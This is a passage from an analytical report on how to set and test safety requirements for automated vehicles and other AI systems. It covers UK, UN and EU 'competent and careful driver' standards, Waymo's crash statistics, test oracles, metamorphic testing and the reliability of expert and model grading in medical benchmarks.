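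The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have turned driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

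This makes the British approach more like operator licensing than it appears from the Act's wording. The government believes that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. But an aircraft in Costello's flight tests performed well in controlled conditions and failed in unexpected ones, and a car could do the same. The Act requires the transport secretary to report on the fleet's safety every year, which would eventually expose a mistake, but only after the vehicles were in use.

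### The competent and careful driver in United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). According to UN News (2026), the standard is to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

The rules come in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes one as a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and EU members, and the other as a template that the United States, China and Canada can choose to adopt. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

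A manufacturer must submit a safety case for the vehicle. Gardner notes that the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real driving, because no single method is enough. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles after approval. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely on these elements more than on tests with fixed pass marks.

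The rules treat "competent and careful" as a general concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept. The manufacturer could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or do both. This suits vehicles with very different uses, but it also lets a manufacturer propose its own human benchmark, so the authority would have to check that the benchmark was not too easy to beat.

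UN Regulation 157, an older and narrower rule adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In its guidance for this regulation, UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, models how a competent and careful driver reacts when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow down.

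If the human driver used as the benchmark would have avoided a crash, the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system only has to make it less severe.

This driver is competent, but not especially careful. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) points out that the regulation's original models either do nothing or brake fully, whereas a defensive driver slows down early and may never face the emergency. When the researchers modelled a driver who anticipates danger in this way, fewer crashes counted as unpreventable, and the model matched real traffic data better than three alternatives. UNECE's guidance now includes a model of this kind as a second option. Regulators can therefore make a human-based standard stricter by modelling a more careful driver.

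### The European Union's numerical criterion

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". Each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria but must take into account available information on accidents, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology.

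A footnote suggests that a manufacturer could aim for no more than one death in ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, adding requirements for automated valet parking but leaving the footnote unchanged.

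The EU also sets some requirements that no human could meet. One concerns a car that cuts in front of the automated vehicle. The regulation's table of limits follows this formula for the shortest warning at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash:

T = v/2b + d + r/2

Here v is the speed at which the vehicles are closing, b is the deceleration, d is the delay before braking starts, and r is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary automated car, b is 6 metres per second squared, d is 0.1 seconds and r is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, T is 1.64 seconds. With the 1.15-second delay of the UN's model driver, T would be about 2.7 seconds. The Commission based this requirement on what machines can do, so the EU expects the machine to avoid crashes that the model driver could not.

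### From deaths per mile to failures per hour

Road statistics usually give deaths per mile, while software standards use failures per hour. Multiplying the death rate by an average speed puts both on the same scale:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States for 2022, and a rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, the 2022 rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in 2.5 million hours. Assuming 20 miles per hour gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and assuming 60 gives 8 × 10⁻⁷, both within the same order of magnitude.

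| Standard | Rate per hour | Compared with US drivers |
|---|---|---|
| US road deaths, 2022, at 30 mph | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| EU indicative criterion | 10⁻⁷ | 4 times stricter |
| Road vehicle software, level D | 10⁻⁸ | 40 times stricter |
| Aviation software, level A | 10⁻⁹ | 400 times stricter |

The software rates are Lohn's rough equivalents for each grade. On these figures, a regulator who held self-driving cars to the strictest automotive software grade would demand about 40 times fewer fatal failures than one who held them to the standard of the average American driver. A regulator who used aviation software as the standard would demand about 400 times fewer.

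However, the rows are not directly comparable, because the first two count deaths from all causes on the road, while the software rates apply to dangerous failures of a single function, and a car has many functions. Suppose a driving system has 40 functions, each fails dangerously at the level D rate, and every such failure kills one person. The system would then cause 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same as American drivers. If only one failure in ten killed someone, the system would be ten times safer than those drivers. The gap between the human and software rates is therefore widest when a regulator applies the level D rate to the whole task of driving.

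Nuclear safety analysts also quantify human error, but per task rather than per hour. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) uses error probabilities from IDHEAS-Data, a collection of human error data from the US nuclear regulator. They range from 0.004 to 0.014 for errors at the interface between a person and a system. The paper assumes a 0.1 probability that an operator who has to step in when something goes wrong will fail, a common kind of rule of thumb in industrial safety.

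By comparison, the strictest level of IEC 61508 allows occasionally used safety equipment about one failure in 10,000 uses. The interface errors are 40 to 140 times as frequent, and operators' failures to step in are 1,000 times as frequent. Here too, the required reliability differs by more than a factor of ten depending on whether the requirement is modeled on people or equipment.

### Waymo's safety record

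The best evidence that a machine can meet a human target comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers in the same places, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 82% fewer that caused any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

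The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too few miles to compare. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night.

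The human benchmark depends heavily on the city and the unit of measurement. In San Francisco, it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but in Phoenix it is only 1.95. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. The same cars could therefore be far safer than human drivers in one city and only slightly safer in another. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The second figure is the fair comparison for a single company's fleet.

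Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type. These are the main ones:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

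Front-to-rear crashes improved least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include every crash regardless of fault, even those in which a human driver hits a stopped Waymo car from behind.

The results for injuries are also statistically firm. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the human benchmark. If random variation is the only source of error, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes with serious injuries, the count was about three against an expected 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for possible errors in the benchmark. The serious-injury count could rise, because Waymo sets aside crashes for which it has not yet received the police report.

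Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The latest figure is 82%, over almost 40 times the distance. Their most recent peer-reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, as the UK Government notes. Among crash types, the paper reports the largest reduction for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

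Most of this research comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. But the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports, though Waymo took part in that research too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

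Nobody has yet shown that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The serious-injury category includes deaths, but the company says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. At the national average, there would be between three and four deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. That average includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets, but it shows that there would be few deaths to compare and that one bad crash could change the result. In simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but this kind of simulation can only cover crashes that people have already had.

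Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 abilities they looked for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver, so a human performance target can clearly rule out a bad system.

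### Average, careful or best

British and UN rules set the standard at a careful and competent driver, while Waymo compares its crash rate with the average for everyone on the road, including drunk drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulations, it does use a model of such a driver, which it describes as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

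For Waymo, it may not matter much whether the target is an average driver or a careful one. Its cars have 18% as many injury crashes as the average driver, so a careful driver would have to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's crashes to do better. This seems unlikely, since careful drivers also make mistakes and other people run into them. If a company's cars were only 20% safer than the average driver, the choice of target could decide whether regulators approved them.

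Britain's Law Commission also consulted on a stricter option, the standard of a human driver who never causes an at-fault accident. Many people would want a machine to meet this standard. However, a regulator would have to decide who was at fault in every crash, and an automated car could meet the standard while often getting into accidents that a more defensive driver would have avoided.

The best available driver may soon be a machine. A robotaxi that only matched the average person would have more than five times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars do now. A passenger choosing between them would not care much that the worse one was as good as a human. A purely human target would not rise as the technology improved. Of the three sets of rules, the EU rules address this most directly, because they require manufacturers to consider the state of the art as well as human performance.

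### How safe the public wants machines to be

When the Law Commission consulted on its options, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public, so these percentages are weak evidence of what most people think.

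The British government also commissioned six workshops with members of the public in three places. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

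A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that requiring self-driving vehicles to be safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for them. These findings suggest that people want machines to be better than the drivers they see around them, but they don't show whether a regulator should ask for half as many deaths or a tenth as many.

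Too strict a requirement can do harm by delaying safer vehicles. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared putting slightly safer vehicles on the road early with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the early start could prevent more harm. British officials make a similar argument against a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. The argument is strong if the early vehicles really are safer, but the evidence has to establish that first.

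### Safeguards built around human mistakes

People often make mistakes, and industries that depend on people have added safeguards to catch those mistakes. Replacing a person with a machine that performs only as well may also remove one of those safeguards.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* gives figures for an industrial plant with three layers of protection. The control system fails once in 100 demands, the operator fails to step in once in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100. If the failures are independent:

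P(accident) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Now suppose that an AI system replaces both the control system and the operator, and that it fails once in 100 demands. It is ten times as reliable as the operator and as reliable as the old control system, but only two layers remain, so the probability of an accident rises to one in 10,000. To keep the plant as safe as before, the AI system would have to fail only once in 1,000 demands, so a target taken from the operator's own error rate would be 100 times too lenient.

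An AI system that is less reliable than a person can still reduce errors when the two work together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who notices 80% of hazards and an AI system that notices 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 8%, compared with 20% for the person alone. The paper also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Results like these are a good reason to give a doctor an AI assistant, but not evidence that it could work alone.

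Roads are easier in this respect. Under British policy, roads and vehicles should keep drivers' inevitable mistakes from killing people, and a crash barrier works equally well whoever is driving. A fully automated car has no driver to take over when its automation fails, so the EU requires it to stop in the safest place it can find if it develops a serious fault or reaches the edge of its operating domain. Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations. Crash rates measure what happens on the road, so they already reflect the loss of the driver and everything the company has put in the driver's place. An examination score does not reflect such changes, which is a reason to be wary of the median score that Bergman and colleagues would require of medical AI.

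### A better average and new kinds of harm

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, asks whether new kinds of harm are acceptable if the average improves. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and the automated vehicles that replace them kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 120 to 70, but deaths rise by 50% among pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the vehicles.

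A regulator who looked only at the total would approve them. The British draft would make that harder, because it asks manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it does not say how large an increase would be disproportionate.

Waymo's published results show no such shift for the groups they cover. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. But the results don't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, and a car could become more dangerous to a small group without much effect on the total. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, so a new version with a serious fault could do a lot of harm before the average changed, particularly if the whole fleet had received it.

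Some new harms would be unacceptable even if no group became worse off overall. If an automated car drives into a pedestrian who is crossing in plain view, few people will accept as an excuse that it has prevented several other crashes. A human driver who did the same could face prosecution, however good their record was.

The EU deals with such cases by adding fixed requirements to the overall target. An automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace with nothing blocking the view. If it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. A manufacturer can't make up for failing these requirements by having fewer crashes elsewhere.

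## Whether a task without a defined correct output can have a testable requirement

The EU's rule that an automated car must not hit a pedestrian crossing in plain view is easy to test. Testers can pull a dummy across the road at walking pace and see whether the car hits it, without working out how hard the car should have braked.

The argument for licensing AI depends on the lack of complete requirements for tasks such as driving, but a system can be tested without them. A requirement is testable if there is a reliable way to tell whether the system met it. If the requirements that matter for safety are testable, an authority can hold a machine to them without treating it as a human operator.

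### The test oracle problem

A test consists of an input, a program, the program's output and an oracle that decides whether the output is acceptable. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates this with a program that identifies leap years. A tester enters 1900 and the program outputs "no". To check this output, the tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. This rule is short enough for a second program to check every year automatically. For most software, testers have no such rule or would find it impractical to apply, which engineers call the test oracle problem.

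The problem is much older than today's neural networks. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to 1978 and count 694 publications on the subject and related topics by 2012. By then, engineers were used to working with partial oracles, which can be used to check only some outputs. The crudest is to check whether the program crashes, since a crash is a failure whatever the program was meant to compute. When testers have nothing better, a person checks the output against an informal understanding of what the program is for.

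Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They concede that oracles cannot in general be both. Checking for crashes is complete but not sound, since a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. Most substitutes for a specification are closer to the crash check than to the leap-year rule, because failing them is good evidence that something is wrong but passing them is much weaker evidence that the output is right.

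### Judging outcomes in hindsight

Tate and colleagues propose normative oracles for licensing military systems. Each contains a standard of desirable behaviour, a method of comparing the system's behaviour with that standard, and a score. The standard does not have to specify the ideal behaviour. It may be hard to choose a good path over rough ground, but it is easy to see when a robot has got stuck. A tester could require the robot to reach the far side within an hour, check a recording of its journey against that requirement, and score the run as a pass or a fail.

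Driving as a whole can have a testable requirement based on outcomes, even though nobody can specify the correct output for some parts of it. Waymo, for example, could count crashes over 271 million miles without working out the correct steering angle for every moment.

A single outcome depends on luck as well as skill. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning will usually get home safely, and a patient may die after faultless treatment. Luck averages out over many cases, but the tester has to wait for those cases, and some of them will involve injuries. In medicine, the tester also can't see how the same patient would have done under a different treatment.

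Testers can learn more from each case by scoring the steps as well as the result. In their companion volume, Tate and colleagues break down how their imaginary self-driving lorry would handle a stop sign. It must detect the sign from 50 metres away with a probability above 99.999%, and locate it with half the error allowable for the decision to stop. A lorry that noticed the sign at ten metres would fail even if it managed to stop. The figures are only illustrative, and one is impossible to meet, because no sensor can make the lorry 100% certain that no traffic is in the way before it moves off. Somebody would have to replace that figure with an acceptable error rate.

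Engineers sometimes build an oracle into the finished product, and it then needs its own test. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. The developers had made a check for misaligned data packets part of the routine that handled them but set no standard for the routine itself, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

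These oracles do not always remove human judgement. Tate and colleagues accept that some will consist entirely of experts' opinions.

### Checking answers against each other

A tester who does not know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. The squares of 7 and −7 must be equal, whatever they are. Adding a few specks of dust far from the road to a car's laser scan must not make the car miss a pedestrian on the road that it had detected without them. Changing a patient's name should not change the recommended dose of an antibiotic.

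A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's outputs should be related when its input is altered in a given way. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed testing software with these relations in 1998, in a report reissued as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester alters an input according to the relation, runs the program on both versions and reports a failure if the outputs are not related as they should be. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that somebody has to define the relation only once. A program can then apply it to millions of pairs, and nobody has to label the answers.

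Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks from the research literature and tried 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for some relations. Those models are now old, so the quality of the tests is more relevant today than the failure rates, which are a poor guide to current models. When the researchers checked 937 apparent failures by hand, only about 62% were real. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the group's testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

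Most of the false alarms came from the ambiguity of language. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. Relations between numbers, such as distances and speeds, should cause fewer false alarms.

A more basic limitation is that a system can be consistent and wrong. A car that never detects pedestrians will pass the dust test every time. A regulator could still make such relations a condition of approval, because testers can check them with little effort and a real violation reveals a fault. But these checks can't show how often the system's answers are correct.

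### Training data as a specification

When developers train a network on examples, those examples may be part of its specification. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) treats the specification of a driving network as a combination of written rules, such as traffic laws, and data that implicitly show which outputs belong with which inputs. Engineers normally validate a specification before building from it, so they would also have to check the data and remove, for example, any recordings of risky driving.

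The researchers tried this on a network that suggests manoeuvres to a car on a motorway. It takes 84 inputs, including the car's own speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. One written rule was that the network must never suggest moving quickly to the left when another vehicle is there. They confirmed that the training data contained no such manoeuvre, trained networks of several sizes on that data, and used a solver to find the fastest leftward movement each network could suggest in that situation.

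The answer was about 0.5 metres per second for one network and 2.1 for another that was only slightly larger. Cheng and colleagues were surprised to find that some networks broke the rule, although the training data contained no examples of breaking it. Examples show the right output only for the situations they contain, and each network generalises differently to other situations. Without the written rule, there would have been no grounds to reject the network that produced the higher speed. Training data are therefore an incomplete specification, and they help least in unfamiliar situations, where a tester most needs a specification.

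### What people can still recognise

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) derives a requirement for machine vision from human eyesight. The requirement is that a change to an image should not affect the machine's decisions if it does not affect people's. The paper applies it to deciding whether a picture contains a car.

The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including adding frost, blurring and changing the brightness. They measured how much each alteration degraded the image on a scale from 0, for no visible loss, to 1. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each kind of alteration, the researchers estimated the point at which people's performance fell by a statistically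 significant amount.

With frost, people remained as accurate as before up to 0.84 on the scale, and kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. This led to two requirements for a network:

- With frost up to 0.84, it must be at least as accurate as it is on the original pictures.
- With frost up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable.

Testers need the right answer for every picture to check accuracy, but they can check whether the system's answers stay the same without knowing any of the right answers. The requirement that answers stay the same is in effect a metamorphic relation whose limit comes from human performance.

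The researchers checked 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.57% of the original pictures correctly and 99.07% of the frosted ones, so its errors more than doubled, from 43 to 93 in 10,000. The networks are several years old and had not been trained on pictures covering the whole range people can tolerate. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training might enable them to pass. The study's method matters more than these results because it turns "recognise a car through frost" into something a program can check automatically.

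The accuracy requirement compares a network only with itself, so a bad network can pass. In the paper's small worked example, ResNet50 correctly classifies only a third of the original pictures and a third of those with altered brightness, and it satisfies the requirement. A regulator would have to add a minimum accuracy for clear pictures.

The limits also apply only to the kind of pictures used in the experiment. For a second collection with much lower resolution, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a road authority would have to repeat the experiment with images from real car cameras. It might also want to show people each image for longer than a fifth of a second. That time was meant to make the comparison fair to machines, but a driver who looks for a full second can probably recognise cars through heavier frost. The method also tests only the alterations that somebody thought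 to include. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, while the checklist they drew on has 954 relevant hazards for machine vision.

### Radar, cameras and the limits of specification

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), by engineers at the aviation company Xwing, compares two ways for an aircraft to detect others nearby. Radar is its example of a method that engineers can specify well. A radar sends out a pulse with known properties, and physics determines what comes back. An echo that returns after 20 microseconds, for instance, has come from an object about three kilometres away. Engineers can model every step from the pulse to the detection, using well-understood mathematics to separate targets from noise.

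In a camera image, the same aircraft may be a dark speck against a cloud or a bright one against a forest, and a single image does not directly record its distance. The weather, the light and the background all affect the image, and engineers cannot practically model them all. They therefore have to analyse the camera system from the top down, by training a network and measuring how well it performs, whereas they can analyse the radar from the bottom up, starting with physics.

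Gariel and colleagues would still set maximum rates for missed aircraft and false alarms within a defined operating domain, both overall and in particular conditions, such as when another aircraft is close and visibility is good. Testers would use images from flights that the developers had not used for training, preferably collected by an independent party.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends the same form of requirement for detecting pedestrians, with a performance target and the conditions in which it must hold, including a degraded camera. The target can come from an analysis of the whole system. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), for example, a system confirms a sign only after the network has detected it in enough images in a series.

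Suppose that the system needs three detections in five images, and that the network finds the sign in 90% of images. If its misses are independent, then:

P(confirmed) = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

An authority that wants the system to confirm 99.1% of signs could therefore require a 90% success rate per image from the network. In practice, the required rate would have to be higher, because misses in consecutive images are rarely independent.

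For a system that uses a camera, engineers can specify the conditions in which it must work and the error rate it must achieve, but they cannot define the correct output in terms of pixels, so a person still has to label each test image. This matters little for most images, because people nearly always agree on the label. It can still be very hard to prove that a network meets the requirement. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that a classifier that fails once in 100 million images is still unusable in a car that can tolerate only one failure in a billion.

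### Experts, rubrics and model graders

People agree much less about whether a page of medical advice is acceptable, so testers often divide the question into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. One criterion might be whether the answer tells a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a large test of medical conversations, marks answers against criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 of these judgements by 186 doctors. At least two doctors judged each of 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

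The disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors. Differences in how generously doctors marked overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Doctors mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split over borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Doctors can apparently agree on whether an answer handles uncertainty sensibly even when they do not know the diagnosis.

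Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but probably not by much, because missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

Because experts are slow and expensive, testers increasingly use another AI model as the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared one such grader, Gemma-4-31B, with the HealthBench doctors, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The model scored 0.698 against the doctors' marks, while the doctors scored 0.672 against each other's. By this measure, the model grades as well as a doctor, but two doctors agree only moderately well.

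Model graders also disagree with each other. Gemma was more lenient than OpenAI's original grader on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on general ones, so no single correction can convert one grader's scores into the other's. A regulator that required a score of 90% would also need to specify the grader for the requirement to have a clear meaning.

Experts in other professions also disagree about which work is better. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two pieces of work would agree about half the time.

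Experts may disagree about which of two reports is better, and this is sometimes harmless because both are good. But a ranking does not show whether either report is acceptable. A system could win most of its comparisons and still make a dangerous mistake in one report out of 50, so a regulator concerned with safety would have to ask experts whether each report is acceptable.

Licensing does not remove this problem, because a board that examines an AI system on open-ended cases also needs examiners who can tell good answers from bad ones. Authorities already license people whose work experts judge inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of them, and on only 48% of a borderline type. A medical board can tolerate such disagreement in an examination that only screens out incompetent candidates, but it is a much greater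 obstacle to showing that an AI system rarely fails.

### How grading errors hide failures

Suppose that a grader gives the right verdict 95% of the time, and is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers. If a system fails in a fraction f of its tasks, the share that the grader passes is:

score = 0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × f

A perfect system would score 95%. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks scores 94.91%, and one that fails once in 10,000 scores 94.99%, so a tenfold difference in reliability changes the score by only 0.08 percentage points.

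In 10,000 tasks, the less reliable system fails about ten times. The grader catches nine or ten of these failures but also rejects about 500 good answers, so nearly all the reported failures are grader errors.

A tester can calculate the failure rate from the score only if they know the grader's accuracy very precisely. If the grader is actually right 94.9% of the time, a perfect system scores 94.9%, and a tester who assumes 95% will conclude that it fails about once in 900 tasks. That much precision seems unrealistic for graders like those in *MeditronFO*, whose strictness varies by type of criterion.

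Repeated grading helps if the graders make independent mistakes. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle need only be clearly better than a coin toss for a tester to reach any desired confidence by consulting it often enough. With several graders who are each right 95% of the time, a majority vote gives these results:

| Independent graders | Wrong verdicts | Score if the system fails once in 1,000 | Score if it fails once in 10,000 |
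|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94.91% | 94.99% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 99.18% | 99.27% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.78% | 99.87% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 99.90% | 99.99% |

With nine graders, the scores are almost exactly the true success rates. But suppose all the graders are wrong about the same 1% of tasks, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated guideline. That is ten times as many tasks as the first system fails, and the two systems then score no better than 98.90% and 98.99%, however many graders vote.

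Asking the same model nine times is an especially weak form of repetition, because it may well make the same mistake each time. Similarly, when Terragni's group ran their metamorphic tests ten times, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Rerunning a test does not remove a false alarm caused by a faulty paraphrase. Testers who want to rely on a panel of graders would have to measure how often its members are wrong together.

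Experts could instead review only the answers that the grader rejects. For the system that fails once in 1,000 tasks, they would review about 510 of 10,000 answers and find around 95% of the real failures. At an hour per answer, this would save about 9,500 hours compared with reviewing every answer, and the estimated failure rate would still be close to the true one.

The method works only if the grader detects most of the failures. If the system and the grader both classify an unsafe dose as safe, the grader will pass the answer and no expert will see it. The experts must also be able to recognise a failure. They can recognise a dose ten times too high, but for the borderline answers that divided the HealthBench doctors, a larger panel would only measure more exactly how many doctors hold each opinion. Somebody must then decide what counts as a failure, for example any answer that two doctors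 out of five consider harmful. That rule makes the requirement testable, but choosing it means deciding how much risk to accept, and more grading cannot show whether that decision is right.

### Tasks with full, partial and judgement-based requirements

These methods leave regulators in very different positions depending on the task:

| Task | What testers can check | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
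| Braking at a calculated distance | Every output, against a formula | Whether the formula suits the road |
| Detecting aircraft, signs or pedestrians | Error rates in stated conditions, against people's labels | Performance in conditions that nobody listed |
| Driving a whole journey | Crashes, fixed prohibitions and consistency | Which of several safe manoeuvres is best |
| Advising a patient or writing a professional report | Clear errors, such as prescribing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy | Whether borderline advice is acceptable |

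Braking and detection both have testable requirements. The requirement for detection is statistical, so testers can show that a network is accurate enough even if they can't say in advance what it should do with each image. The claim that nobody can write complete requirements is therefore a weak reason to license such systems as if they were human operators.

Partial requirements cover much of what matters for safety in driving. A car that never moves breaks no prohibition and never crashes, so a regulator must also require the car to complete its journeys. Most of what remains is a choice between acceptable manoeuvres, which a safety regulator can leave to the manufacturer.

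The premise behind licensing is strongest for advice and professional work, which rest largely on judgement. Testers can catch gross errors, but they have no agreed standard for many answers that are neither grossly wrong nor clearly right. A licensing board would have to rely on the same experts, who would still disagree about those answers. It could limit the system to simpler cases and withdraw permission if patients came to harm, but its examination would not measure a low failure rate any better than a software test would.

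## How much testing it takes to establish a failure rate

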